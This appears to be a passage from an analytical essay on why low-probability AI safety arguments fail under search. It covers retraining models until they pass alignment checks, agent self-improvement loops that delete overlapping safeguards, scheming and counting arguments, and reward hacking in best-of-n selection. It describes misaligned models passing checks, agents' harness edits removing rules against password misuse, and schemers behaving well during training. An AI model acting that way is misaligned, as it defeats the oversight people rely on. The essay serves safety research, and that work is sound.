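| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 4 | 98.8% |

A customer should worry more about a model that passed its safety check after two failures than about one that was never checked. Unless the customer knows how many attempts there were, they can't tell this pass from a pass on the first attempt, just as a reader who sees a psychologist's one significant result can't tell whether she ran 19 other tests.

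Retraining until a model passes does not make the passing model more likely to be bad if each new candidate is independently good or bad at a known rate, as with programs generated at random until one passes its tests. Suppose each attempt has a 50 percent chance of yielding a good model, good models always pass, and bad models pass about 10 percent of the time. The final model then has a 9 percent chance of being bad, whether it took one attempt or twenty.

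The most important factor is whether the attempts share a cause of failure. A company that changes a few settings and trains again is probably closer to the first example, since a flaw in its data or general approach would affect every attempt. Switching to a substantially different method brings it closer to the second.

### Validating a model and training it to pass

Developers can also use a check during training by penalising the model whenever it fails. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, argued that this is much worse than saving the check for the end. He was responding to the view that developers who detect *misalignment* (a difference between a model's aims and what people want) can only stop AI development or train against the detector.

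His example is a developer with a list of training ideas, of which 10 percent produce aligned models. Aligned models pass a test 90 percent of the time and misaligned ones 10 percent of the time. A tiny change to a misaligned model's weights would be enough to make it pass.

If the developer adds a penalty for failing the test, MacDermott expects the resulting model to be aligned only about 10 percent of the time, because training would make the small change a misaligned model needs to pass the test without changing its aims. He concedes that this is a judgement about the path training would take and can't be derived from the numbers alone.

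If the developer instead keeps the test out of training, discards any model that fails it, and picks another idea at random, nine aligned and nine misaligned models pass out of every 100, so the final model is aligned 50 percent of the time. This follows from Bayes' rule, because nothing has adjusted the misaligned models to pass the test.

MacDermott compares two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops passers-by and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first to succeed probably speaks French. Bob uses the same test but puts the sentence on a poster up the street, so people who speak no French can look up the answer before they reach him.

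MacDermott acknowledges that if only 1 percent of models were aligned and they were only twice as likely to pass as the others, a pass would raise the chance of alignment to just 2 percent. He also notes that developers normally use earlier validation scores to choose their next idea rather than picking it at random. This reintroduces some overfitting, although he thinks the problem is much smaller in practice than with direct training.

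A reader objected that success is probably correlated across the ideas on the list, because alignment may be easy, in which case many of them work, or hard, in which case almost none do. The reply was that some ideas will fail even if alignment is easy, so testing would still help. How much it helps depends on the correlation. Suppose there is an even chance that 20 percent of the ideas work and an even chance that none do. The average is still 10 percent, and a pass on a single attempt still means a 50 percent chance of alignment. But retrying until a model passes gives only a 35 percent chance, because in the hard case the developer keeps retrying until a misaligned model passes. If either all the ideas work or none do, with a 10 percent chance that all do, retrying gives a 10 percent chance, which is no better than MacDermott's estimate for training against the test.

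*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that each failure should lower the developer's estimate of how good the ideas are, because similar people came up with them and successive training runs may be nearly identical. In the example with the even chance, a model that passed on the eleventh attempt would have only a 19 percent chance of being aligned. The reply recommends using a good test to identify and drop bad ideas instead of drawing from the same list again.

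The reply disagrees with MacDermott mainly about the share of models that are aligned before the test. As with a DNA match, a pass multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio. In MacDermott's example, the odds before the test are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 9, so a pass gives even odds. Training against the test may lower the ratio to 1, but it may also improve the odds before the test. If it made the test worthless but raised the share of aligned models from 10 to 60 percent, a model that passed would have a 60 percent chance of being aligned, compared with 50 percent if the test were kept out of training. The reply suggests that this could happen if training shapes a model's values early, before the model is capable enough to fake a good result. It also notes that companies may be able to discard only a few runs if each costs something like $10 billion. A later post, *Should We Train Against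 (CoT) Monitors?*, likewise argues that training on imperfect measures of good behaviour can help to produce it.

MacDermott is right that training on a test makes a pass weaker evidence, but the reply is also right that the training may still improve the model. A developer who trains on a test needs a different one to find out whether the model has improved.

Experiments have had mixed results. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, found that training data produced by practice against a safety screen could pass the screen and still make a small research model misaligned. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods that improved models' scores on safety benchmarks for ten kinds of failure. The best methods also helped on tests the agents had not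 optimized for. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* cautions that such tests are only proxies, and that nobody checked whether the gains would persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

### Losing safeguards one at a time

Some AI agents improve themselves by editing their *harness*, the prompts, notes and rules around a fixed language model. An *acceptance gate* runs the old and new versions on a batch of tasks and keeps the edit only if the new version does better. Here too, developers repeat a check until something passes, but each version builds on the last.

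*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) examines how this process affects overlapping safeguards. Engineers add overlapping safeguards so that an accident would require several failures at once. But if two rules each prevent the same harm, deleting one has almost no visible effect on safety. The gate's decision then depends only on whether the deletion helped with the tasks, so it may accept the deletion.

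In one of So and colleagues' two simulated environments, an agent worked with notes containing login details for various apps. As a trap, the note in some tasks also held another user's working password, which the agent did not need. Four written rules were meant to stop the agent from using it. The researchers measured misuse under all 16 combinations of the rules and called a combination protected if misuse was 5 percent or less. For the main model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, either of two rules was enough alone, while the other two only reduced misuse. The full set therefore had a *margin* of two, the smallest number of deletions that could leave the agent unprotected.

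The researchers ran 411 improvement loops across both environments, under ten kinds of gate. In 393 of them, each round proposed deleting one of the remaining safeguards at random, to see whether the gate would allow it. A loop normally had eight rounds, with 40 tasks per batch, about four of which contained a trap. Deletions that left the agent protected caused new misuse in 1.6 percent of trap tasks, so a batch with four traps would reveal new misuse only about 6 percent of the time. For deletions that left it unprotected, the figure was 42 percent.

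The table shows the results of six loops for each of five gates in the password environment. The last column gives the misuse rate when a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, used the final harnesses.

| What the gate requires | Loops that ended unprotected | Average final margin | Misuse with the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More tasks solved | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| More tasks solved, and no new harm in the batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
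| More tasks solved, and no new harm in 120 extra runs | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| More tasks solved, and still protected after losing any one safeguard | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| A statistically significant improvement | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

With 120 extra runs, the gate prevented visible harm, but one more deletion would have removed the protection from five of the six final harnesses. The weaker model relied mainly on a rule that labelled each note with its owner, and some of the loops had deleted that rule because DeepSeek didn't need it. The argument that several safeguards would all have to fail is weak if a search has already removed most of them.

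The simplest gate accepted 48 percent of the proposed deletions, mostly because of chance differences between two runs on the same batch. The final harnesses under this gate solved slightly fewer new tasks than the original. Requiring statistical significance cut acceptance to 4 percent, but small risks add up over many rounds, and So and colleagues projected a 19 percent chance of losing protection by round 64.

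A significance test guards against lucky results, but it doesn't help when removing a safeguard really does improve performance. In the second environment, an agent had to clear out old data without deleting anything still in use. With only three steps per task, DeepSeek solved 30 percent of ordinary tasks with all the safeguards and 100 percent with none. Under the significance gate, 7 of 12 loops then lost protection. Larger batches made this worse. In a version where one key safeguard lowered the success rate by 15 percentage points, all six loops with 20 tasks per batch stayed protected and all six with 40 tasks did not, because the larger batch was better at detecting the drop in success rate.

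Preventing the agent from editing its key safeguard kept all six loops in the three-step environment protected, but lowered task success by 5 percentage points. Testing the harness with each safeguard removed in turn also worked there, but lowered task success by 35 points. Protecting a safeguard's wording is not always enough. In three runs of GEPA, an existing optimizer, every password rule remained unchanged, but two of the final harnesses still led the weaker model to misuse passwords because other instructions had changed. This happened in 2 of 40 runs with one harness and 5 of 40 with the other.

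So and colleagues planted most of the deletions themselves, so their results do not show how often real systems lose safeguards this way. Switching models also caused much less harm with stronger models. Qwen3-30B could solve only about 5 percent of the ordinary password-environment tasks, and few companies would choose such a weak model for that work.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders need to know what a developer did after a failed check to apply any of this to a released model. In an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it does not train directly on its alignment audits or on the monitors it uses during training and deployment. The results still influence training indirectly because the company acts on them, and it acknowledges that repeatedly adjusting a model against an evaluation can have much the same effect as training on it.

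Anthropic's safeguard resembles the division of data into training, validation and test sets. When an audit or the company's own usage monitoring reveals a problem, staff build a small separate evaluation that reproduces it and test fixes on that. They take the training data for the fix from a third source and don't use the original audits to develop it. For subtler problems, the company looks for the underlying cause first, and it has left some behaviours alone because it had not done that work. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one slow case, blackmail in fictional tests, which came to light in what the paper calls Anthropic's first live alignment assessment during training. The fix took several months and used data very unlike the test.

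The April report also discloses that, because of a technical error, the code that assigned rewards could see the model's written reasoning in about 8 percent of training episodes. Anthropic generally avoids rewarding or penalising a model for this reasoning, which monitors read for signs of trouble. Anthropic thought the error might have affected the model's ability to keep secrets, but still judged the overall risk of overfitting to its evaluations to be low.

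These rules make the situation more like MacDermott's held-back test than his penalty. But the report's discussion of overfitting leaves out how many times staff changed the training after a warning sign, which a reader would need for the retraining calculation. This omission matters because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still relies partly on the alignment assessment to argue that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely.

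Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes a way to supply the missing information. Apollo, which evaluates AI models for signs of scheming, wants developers to record each warning sign during training and how they responded, then share the log with outside reviewers. Each fix may be reasonable, but Apollo points out that a long series of them is itself an optimization process. If a developer keeps responding to alarming reasoning by training on nicer-looking reasoning, the result may be hard to distinguish from training on the monitor. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it hopes to carry out such reviews itself, but its argument is consistent with the arithmetic. Apollo also admits that nobody yet knows how much of this optimization pressure is acceptable or has a good way to measure it.

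Outside reviewers have so far had less information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an assessment of the August report for METR, was based only on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. The reviewers expect future reviews to have different terms, following an Anthropic announcement that described greater access for independent evaluators.

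## Would training produce a dangerous model only by bad luck?

Besides testing finished models, developers can try to show in advance that their training method is very unlikely to produce a dangerous one. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for a proposed system called the Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues state the no-search assumption explicitly, which most arguments from improbability do not, and design the training around it.

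### A system that only predicts

Bengio and colleagues want to prevent *implicit agency*, which is goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. They think the usual way of training language models encourages it. The models first learn to imitate text by people, who have goals, and then reinforcement learning rewards them for answers that please raters.

The central part of the Scientist AI is a neural network called the Predictor, which estimates how likely a statement is to be true. It is trained to approximate the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that follows from a fixed set of data and a *prior* (the probabilities assumed before seeing the data). Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for most statements, so training only brings the Predictor's answers closer to it.

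Before training, software labels the data to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". If someone writes on a web page that the earth is flat, the software records that they made that claim. Training then rewards the Predictor for explaining why people write such things, rather than for writing them itself.

Another component, the *Guardrail*, uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the chance of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. It withholds the answer if the increase is too large. This check is only as reliable as the Predictor's estimates of harm.

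The Predictor's training must be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that nothing in it may reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of what its answers would cause once people use them. Suppose that publishing a forecast of a bank run would cause the run. If developers rewarded forecasts for coming true, training would favour Predictors that bring about what they predict. Consequence-invariant training instead scores the forecast only against what the existing data imply. The Predictor can still learn to estimate the effects of its own forecasts, since those effects are facts about the world.

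The formal definition uses swaps of possible futures that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as exchanging heads and tails in every future coin toss. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a Predictor the same way before and after any such swap.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a number that moves up or down one step at a time, where each forecast affects the next move. A Predictor with this symmetry cannot steer the number to +5 from both sides, because for every pull towards +5 it must exert an equal pull towards −5. But it could steer the number to zero, because swapping up and down leaves zero unchanged. The symmetry therefore protects only against steering towards outcomes that have equally likely alternatives. A real Predictor will also make lopsided errors, so Bengio and colleagues require the training process to be symmetric, but not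 every Predictor it produces.

### From three steps to a bound

The safety argument has three steps:

1. Serious harm requires many coordinated errors. For an AI system to escape human oversight, for instance, the Predictor would have to underestimate the danger repeatedly, in ways that fit together.
2. Predictors with such a pattern of errors are rare at every level of *loss*, the overall gap between a Predictor's answers and the posterior.
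3. Training does not strongly favour these Predictors over others with the same loss.

Bengio and colleagues compare the harmful outcome to a needle in a haystack. A search could find it reliably only with some signal that it was getting closer, and their training method is meant to withhold that signal.

They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the Guardrail would raise the odds of the harm by more than a limit the designers have set. Their main theorem is that, at any point in training,

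P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Both definitions group all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their loss. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band when the network's starting weights are random. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction within a band.

After training, the dangerous fraction of each band is at most C_bad times what it was at the start, and so at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall chance of a dangerous Predictor is a weighted average of these fractions, so it cannot exceed C_bad × R_shell either.

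The bands are necessary because training does find very rare networks. Random weights almost never make good predictions, yet training regularly produces networks that do. Bengio and colleagues therefore compare only Predictors with the same loss and ask whether training also favours the dangerous ones among them.

C_bad plays the same role as 1/q in the p/q bound for selection. If R_shell is 10^−30 and C_bad is a million, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most 10^−24. If C_bad is 10^30, the upper bound is 1, so the theorem doesn't limit the chance at all.

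The paper's example is a Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose seriously harming 100 users would require the Predictor to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of them, or 10,000 replies in all. If 1 percent of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. The table extends this example to show what happens if training makes each error more likely.

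| Chance of each error after training | C_bad | Chance of all 10,000 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10^−20,000 |
| 10% | 10^10,000 | 10^−10,000 |
| 50% | 10^16,990 | 10^−3,010 |
| 100% | 10^20,000 | 1 |

C_bad can therefore be extremely large without causing trouble, as long as R_shell is small enough to compensate. But the 1 percent figure is only an illustration, and the paper's theorem does not assume that errors are independent.

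### What is proved and what is assumed

Bengio and colleagues prove the inequality but do not prove that its right-hand side is small. They write that the theorem follows by algebra once the limit C_bad is assumed, and that neither C_bad nor R_shell can be computed directly in practice.

A simpler result does not need C_bad. With unlimited training, the Predictor's answers approach the posterior, so the system becomes as safe as one that used the posterior. The main theorem is meant to cover the imperfect Predictors that finite training produces, which include any that a developer could use.

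An appendix breaks the bound for a single band into four parts. In simplified notation, the dangerous fraction after training is at most

e^(T + I + ln N − S).

S measures how rare harmful patterns of error are under a neutral reference distribution, and N is the number of different patterns that could cause the harm. I accounts for the possibility that random starting weights produce these patterns more often than the neutral distribution does. T measures how well any signal that can influence training, such as the gradient, happens to distinguish the dangerous Predictors from the rest.

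The appendix calculates S only for the case where errors are equally likely to point in any direction. Suppose errors can vary in 10,000 independent directions, and only 100 matter for the harm. On average, 1 percent of the total error (measured by its squared size) falls in those 100 directions. If the harm requires at least 10 percent to fall there, the appendix's formula gives a chance of at most about 2 in 10^314. The chance shrinks exponentially, as it did for the company that bought houses with hidden faults.

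For real networks, Bengio and colleagues assume that S is large, but warn that it can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss. Consequence-invariant training does not make T zero, because a harmless-looking feature of training could be correlated with danger by accident. They expect, but do not prove, that T grows with the number of coordinated errors the harm requires, which is much smaller than the number of possible questions.

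The assumption of rarity is most doubtful when many errors could share a cause. A neural network computes all its answers from the same weights, so a general tendency to underestimate the risks of chatbots could produce all 10,000 errors at once. If one in a billion Predictors in some band had that tendency, R_shell would be at least 10^−9, however many errors the harm required. Similarly, a broken memory chip can cause many errors at once, which undermines the case for error correction.

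Bengio and colleagues recognise that a systematic misunderstanding could be dangerous. They reply that it should be rare and would usually conflict with the Predictor's answers to related questions, such as paraphrases and contradictions, which would raise the Predictor's loss. This expectation is reasonable, but experiments would have to confirm it.

They propose two tests. Researchers could train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small. Finding a few would be harder to interpret, because a determined search can turn up very rare networks. Researchers could also check whether gradients or other features of training predict which Predictors in a band are dangerous. If they do, T may be large.

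### Other ways for a search to enter

One worry is that training could produce an *inner optimizer*, a process inside the network that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that their bound doesn't depend on what causes the errors, and that an inner optimizer would still have to produce a rare pattern of errors, which would add to the loss. But an inner optimizer could be a shared cause that makes coordinated errors less rare. The loss is also an average over a huge number of questions, so errors confined to a few unusual ones might hardly change it.

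The design includes a partial safeguard, an Explainer that writes out possible reasons for an answer in plain language. The Predictor then estimates whether each reason is true, and people can read the result. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network might contain knowledge that never appears in these explanations.

Developers could also select for the consequences of forecasts when they choose among *checkpoints*, the versions of a network saved during training. The rules forbid choosing the checkpoint whose forecasts turned out best after people started using them. Developers may compare checkpoints only on the fixed data. They may add what happened after release to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations.

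Suppose a company breaks this rule by training many Predictors and keeping the one its customers like best. Choosing among a million Predictors can make a dangerous result at most a million times as likely, so a chance of 10^−24 would rise to at most 10^−18, which is still negligible if the original bound was correct. Repeatedly revising the data or the training method in response to customers' reactions would be riskier, because each revision would need its own estimates of C_bad and R_shell.

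Someone might also choose the data or the prior so that even a perfectly honest Predictor would steer people towards harm. Bengio and colleagues think this would be difficult and very unlikely to happen by accident, but their argument does not cover deliberate attacks. The safety-screen experiment by Balcells Obeso and colleagues is a reason to take such attacks seriously.

The starting weights matter too. Bengio and colleagues specify that the Predictor should not start from an existing language model, although they suggest experiments in which it does. A language model has already learned to imitate people, so dangerous patterns might be much more common among Predictors that start from one.

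Several other hazards fall outside the argument. It relies on the posterior's estimate of harm, which may be wrong if the data contain too little about a hazard. The Guardrail checks answers one at a time, but many answers that are acceptable individually could together create an unacceptable risk, so developers need a separate argument that this will not happen. The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, groups of interacting Predictors, or agents built on top of one. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, therefore describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

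The argument also does not apply to today's leading language models, because their developers use reinforcement learning to reward them for results. If deception gets better results, training directly favours it, and the third step fails. The reward hacking cases show how much more common such training can make a behaviour that was rare at the start.

### Counting the possible schemers

Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous Predictors are rare, but an older argument holds that dangerous models may be common. It concerns *scheming*, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, set out the argument in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*.

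A model that does not scheme needs fairly specific goals to score well in training. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now helps it get the power to pursue that goal. More kinds of schemer than non-schemer would therefore score well, so we might expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith puts more trust in a looser argument, that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves serious weight unless we have a reason to think training avoids it.

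Belrose and Pope (2024) replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything useful. Their example is a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million possible problems, and a function that gets the 992 right could give any of 19,999 possible sums as its answer to each of the others. Only about one in 10^185,000,000 of the functions that fit the training problems gets even half of the others right, yet trained networks do get new problems right.

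The mistake is to treat every function as equally likely. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. If we draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a random straight line across the circle, how likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle? The answer is 1/3 if we choose the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. The question has no single answer until we specify how to choose the line. Similarly, we can't use a count of possible AI goals to judge how likely a dangerous one is until we specify how training selects among them.

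### The poisoned networks

Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples, so an inability to represent such functions can't be why networks generalize. An experiment that Belrose and Pope cite shows this. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang and colleagues (2019) mixed deliberately mislabelled examples into the training data, a technique they call poisoning. These networks fitted the original training data almost perfectly but got less than 53 percent of new examples right, where guessing would get 50 percent. A normally trained network fitted the training data perfectly and got 98.5 percent of new examples right.

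Huang and colleagues also saved the ordinary network at regular intervals during training and started a poisoned search from each saved version. They easily found a bad network close to every one, so ordinary training had passed near bad networks throughout without ending up at one.

An argument from improbability would have been right about ordinary training but wrong about poisoned training, because the poisoned loss rewarded the network for getting certain examples wrong. Both used the same network and the same kind of optimization.

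One possible reason ordinary training avoids bad networks is that they have less *volume*, which is roughly the share of all possible weight settings that produce the same behavior. Far more functions fail to generalize than succeed, but each failing function may correspond to far fewer weight settings. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) suggested that solutions that generalize well attract training from a larger region of weight settings, and that the choice of optimizer explains only small differences.

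Recent measurements support this idea. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) found smaller volumes for poisoned networks than for ordinary ones, but notes that its estimates are approximate and that the explanation needs more testing. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) repeated the poisoning on two standard image sets, one of handwritten digits and one of everyday objects. Adding mislabelled examples equal to only about 3 percent of the training data made the resulting networks' volumes noticeably smaller.

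These results partly support Bengio and colleagues, because they show that ordinary training can avoid bad networks that a hostile search finds easily. But the addition example also shows how an estimate of R_shell could go wrong. Training never rewarded the network for its answers to the unseen problems, yet it answered them correctly because one simple rule gives all the right sums. Counting possible sets of answers would have made getting them all right look impossible. If a simple rule could also produce a dangerous pattern of errors, the same kind of count would make dangerous Predictors look much rarer than they are.

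### Counting with the right weights

Defenders of counting arguments have since accepted that some possibilities should count for more than others. In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, several argued for giving simpler goals more weight, because more parameter settings produce simple functions. This weighting correctly predicts that networks generalize. One commenter maintained that goals people would not want still get most of the weight. Another replied that the conclusion then depends entirely on how the possibilities are weighted. Counting tickets works for a lottery because every ticket has the same chance of winning, and nobody has shown that anything similar holds for goals.

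The sceptical commenter pointed to an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023) on a video game in which a program had to collect a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place in just a couple of percent of training games, the program learned to collect it. A huge number of strange strategies would also have fitted those games, but training did not produce any of them.

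A defender answered that such simple programs cannot scheme. A capable schemer would give the right answers in every training game, whatever its goal, so adding more varied games would not rule it out. Researchers can test a network on new examples to detect whether it has memorised its training data and failed to generalize, but a schemer would pass those tests too.

Carlsmith replied to Belrose and Pope that training's success at generalizing is little evidence about whether it favours schemers. He imagined Bob, who lives in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know only that Bob ate out, a Chinese restaurant is a sensible guess. If we then learn that he played golf last week, though the town has many more cinemas than golf courses, we know that he does not choose his leisure activities at random, but we still don't know what he likes to eat.

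Belrose and Pope concluded that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously in future AI systems is perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Their criticism of counting arguments cannot support such a low figure, because refuting an argument for a danger does not show that the danger is unlikely. They also offer some evidence about what training favours. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually with the input, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply when it noticed a chance to escape. This evidence is relevant but too indirect to justify an estimate of 0.1 percent.

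*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* takes a more moderate position. In the comments, its author agrees that a count provides some evidence but thinks it should carry less weight the less it resembles real training. In the author's example, very few of the possible DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would also give it legs. A count would therefore predict that intelligent animals hardly ever have legs, but natural selection made legs common because they were useful.

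The arguments that schemers are common and that dangerous Predictors are rare both need an estimate of how likely training is to produce such models. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* suggests measuring the share of random starting points from which training leads to a particular behaviour. This would be more direct than counting possible goals or measuring volume, because it would already include the effect of training. The paper leaves this measurement to future work.

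## How to tell whether an argument assumes no search

Few arguments from improbability state their no-search assumption as openly as the one for the Scientist AI, so readers usually have to look for it. To find it, they have to ask where the probability came from and what might be selecting among the possibilities. The table answers both questions for the eight cases.

| Case | Reference distribution | What searches | Tries | Partial feedback | Repair |
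|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint match | Pairs of prints that examiners happened to compare | A database search ranked by resemblance | About 470 million fingers | Not needed, since the search covers every print | Evidence unrelated to the resemblance |
| Best reported result | One analysis or model chosen in advance | Researchers and companies choosing what to publish | 27 models in one case, usually undisclosed | Yes, if scores guide the next attempt | New data, or limits on what each score reveals |
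| Hash collision | Hashes that behave like random numbers | Cryptographers and attackers | About 2^63 operations for SHA-1 | Yes | A stronger function or a secret random key |
| Triple memory error | Independent random flips | An attacker hammering memory rows | 72 single bits instead of 59,640 sets of three | Yes, from the delay when hardware corrects an error | Random refreshes, or exact counts of row openings |
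| Network failure on unusual inputs | Random noise or ordinary inputs | Attackers and testers | 33 guided tests instead of 110,000 random ones | Yes, from gradients or predicted risk | Searching for failures before release, which helps only partly |
| Wrong program that passes its tests | Programs that guess the answers | Reinforcement learning | Many training attempts | Yes, especially with partial credit | New tests that played no part in training |
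| Bad model that passes a safety check | One attempt by a bad model | A developer who retrains after each failure | Seldom disclosed | Yes, if failures guide the changes | A count of attempts, and a check kept out of training |
| Dangerous Predictor | Randomly initialised networks with the same loss | Training | Many small steps | The design tries to withhold it | Consequence-invariant training, still unproven |

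Someone wants the failure in only three of these cases: hash collisions, memory errors and hostile inputs to a network. In the others, the search has an ordinary purpose, such as finding a suspect or improving a score, so asking who would want to cause the failure would miss more than half of the cases.

Most of the repairs hinder the search. New tests, secret hash keys and random memory refreshes add randomness that is hidden from the search. Thresholdout and the Ladder reduce the feedback, and SHA-256 makes the search take too much computation to be practical. Counting attempts does not hinder the search, but lets other people take it into account.

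### Four questions

These comparisons suggest four questions to ask about any safety argument that relies on a small probability:

1. What random process does the probability describe?
2. Does anything choose after that process has run, in a way correlated with the failure?
3. How many tries does the chooser get, and what does it learn from each one?
4. Do the safeguards still fail independently when something is searching?

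The order of events matters because a chooser can use only what has already happened. Suppose a guard picks one of 1,000 doors at random and leaves it unlocked. A thief who chose his door yesterday has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting in, and so does a thief who arrives after the guard has left and doesn't know which door is unlocked. A thief who watches the guard gets in every time. Choosing late is dangerous only if the chooser has some information about the result. New tests are therefore good evidence about an old program, since it was written without knowledge of them. Similarly, a secret hash key protects a hash table from an attacker who chooses inputs after the key is set, until the key leaks.

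A selection criterion can be indirectly related to safety. A company that picks its fastest model isn't looking for an unsafe one, but the model may be fast because it skips a safety check. Anyone who argues that the selection is harmless needs a reason to believe that speed is unrelated to safety.

If nobody knows the number of tries, we can work backwards from the risk we would accept. If each try has a one-in-a-billion chance of failure and we accept an overall risk of one in a thousand, the argument holds for up to a million blind tries. We can then ask whether a million tries is plausible, as it would be for an automated training run but not for a committee that meets once a month.

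This calculation fails if the searcher can tell when an attempt is partly right. The searcher can then find one part at a time, as with the digits of the clicking lock, so we need to count the parts. A safety argument that multiplies many small probabilities should therefore explain why nobody could find the necessary errors one at a time.

### A claim from 2026

A recent claim about best-of-n sampling, in which a scorer picks one of many answers, shows how to use these questions. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposes a version of the method that "provably eliminates reward-hacking".

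The proof assumes that the scorer usually agrees with the true ranking when it compares two answers drawn at random from the original model. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but gets the top score. The scorer then misjudges only about 0.2 percent of random pairs, since few pairs contain such an answer. But the highest-scoring of 1,000 random answers is worthless 63 percent of the time, because selecting by score favours the answers that the scorer misjudges.

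Sriraman and Block's version addresses this problem by penalising selection that makes answers much more likely than they were under the original model. If selection could not make any answer more than 20 times as likely, the worthless ones would appear at most 2 percent of the time, however many answers the model wrote. Sriraman and Block prove that their method does not perform worse as the number of answers grows.

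But users also search for prompts. The analysis considers one fixed prompt, and Sriraman and Block note that one can average over prompts afterwards. That average describes ordinary use, but someone who looks for a prompt on which the scorer is unreliable can find one where the assumption fails, even if it holds for nearly every other prompt.

Sriraman and Block measure performance by the *win rate*, which is how often the chosen answer beats one from the original model. A dull answer and a disastrous one each count as a single loss, so a disaster once in 10,000 answers lowers the win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. The theorem solves a real problem with drawing too many answers, but it is not evidence that a model cannot be made to give a catastrophic answer, and Sriraman and Block do not claim that it is.

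### An official precedent

A US government risk assessment assumed no search, even though the terrorists it modeled were certain to search. In 2006, the Department of Homeland Security produced a computer model of the risk that terrorists would release each of 28 biological agents. The model followed an attack through a series of stages, and experts supplied probabilities for what would happen at each stage, including what the terrorists would decide.

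The US National Research Council reviewed the model in 2008 and advised the department not to base decisions on it before correcting its faults. The reviewers thought it reasonable to treat a natural disaster as a random event, but called it a fundamental problem to treat terrorists' decisions only that way. Terrorists can observe a country's defences and change their plans, so the probability that they choose a certain attack "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

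Suppose three biological agents would kill 1,000, 800 and 700 people, and experts estimate the probabilities that terrorists would use each one in an attack at 60, 30 and 10 percent. The expected number of deaths in an attack is 910. The government then buys a vaccine that makes the first agent harmless. If the probabilities stay the same, the expected number falls by about two thirds, to 310. But terrorists who know about the vaccine will use the second agent instead. If they always choose the deadliest attack available, the vaccine reduces deaths by only a fifth, from 1,000 to 800.

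The National Research Council proposed three kinds of model that calculate attackers' choices from their goals and circumstances. In one, the government invests in defences, the attackers see them and choose the most damaging response, and the government then reacts with whatever it has bought. The reviewers also objected to how the department's model handled repeated attacks, because they believed the first attack would change all of the model's assumptions.

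They considered probability theory well suited to the task, and accepted that experts could estimate terrorists' decisions if the estimates took account of the defences, though they called this daunting. They also found mathematical errors and disease models more detailed than the data could support, so their advice was based on more than how terrorists were modelled.

Models of intelligent attackers can err in the other direction by assuming that attackers always find the best attack. Real terrorists may know little about the defences or choose a familiar weapon over a deadlier one, so such a model gives something closer to an upper limit on the harm than a forecast. It is still useful for deciding which defences to buy, because it shows where a determined attacker would go next.

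### Safeguards with shared failures

Many AI developers rely on *defence in depth*, which means using several safeguards so that one can work if another fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate its appeal with ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together one time in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10 percent of the time, and nine of the techniques add nothing.

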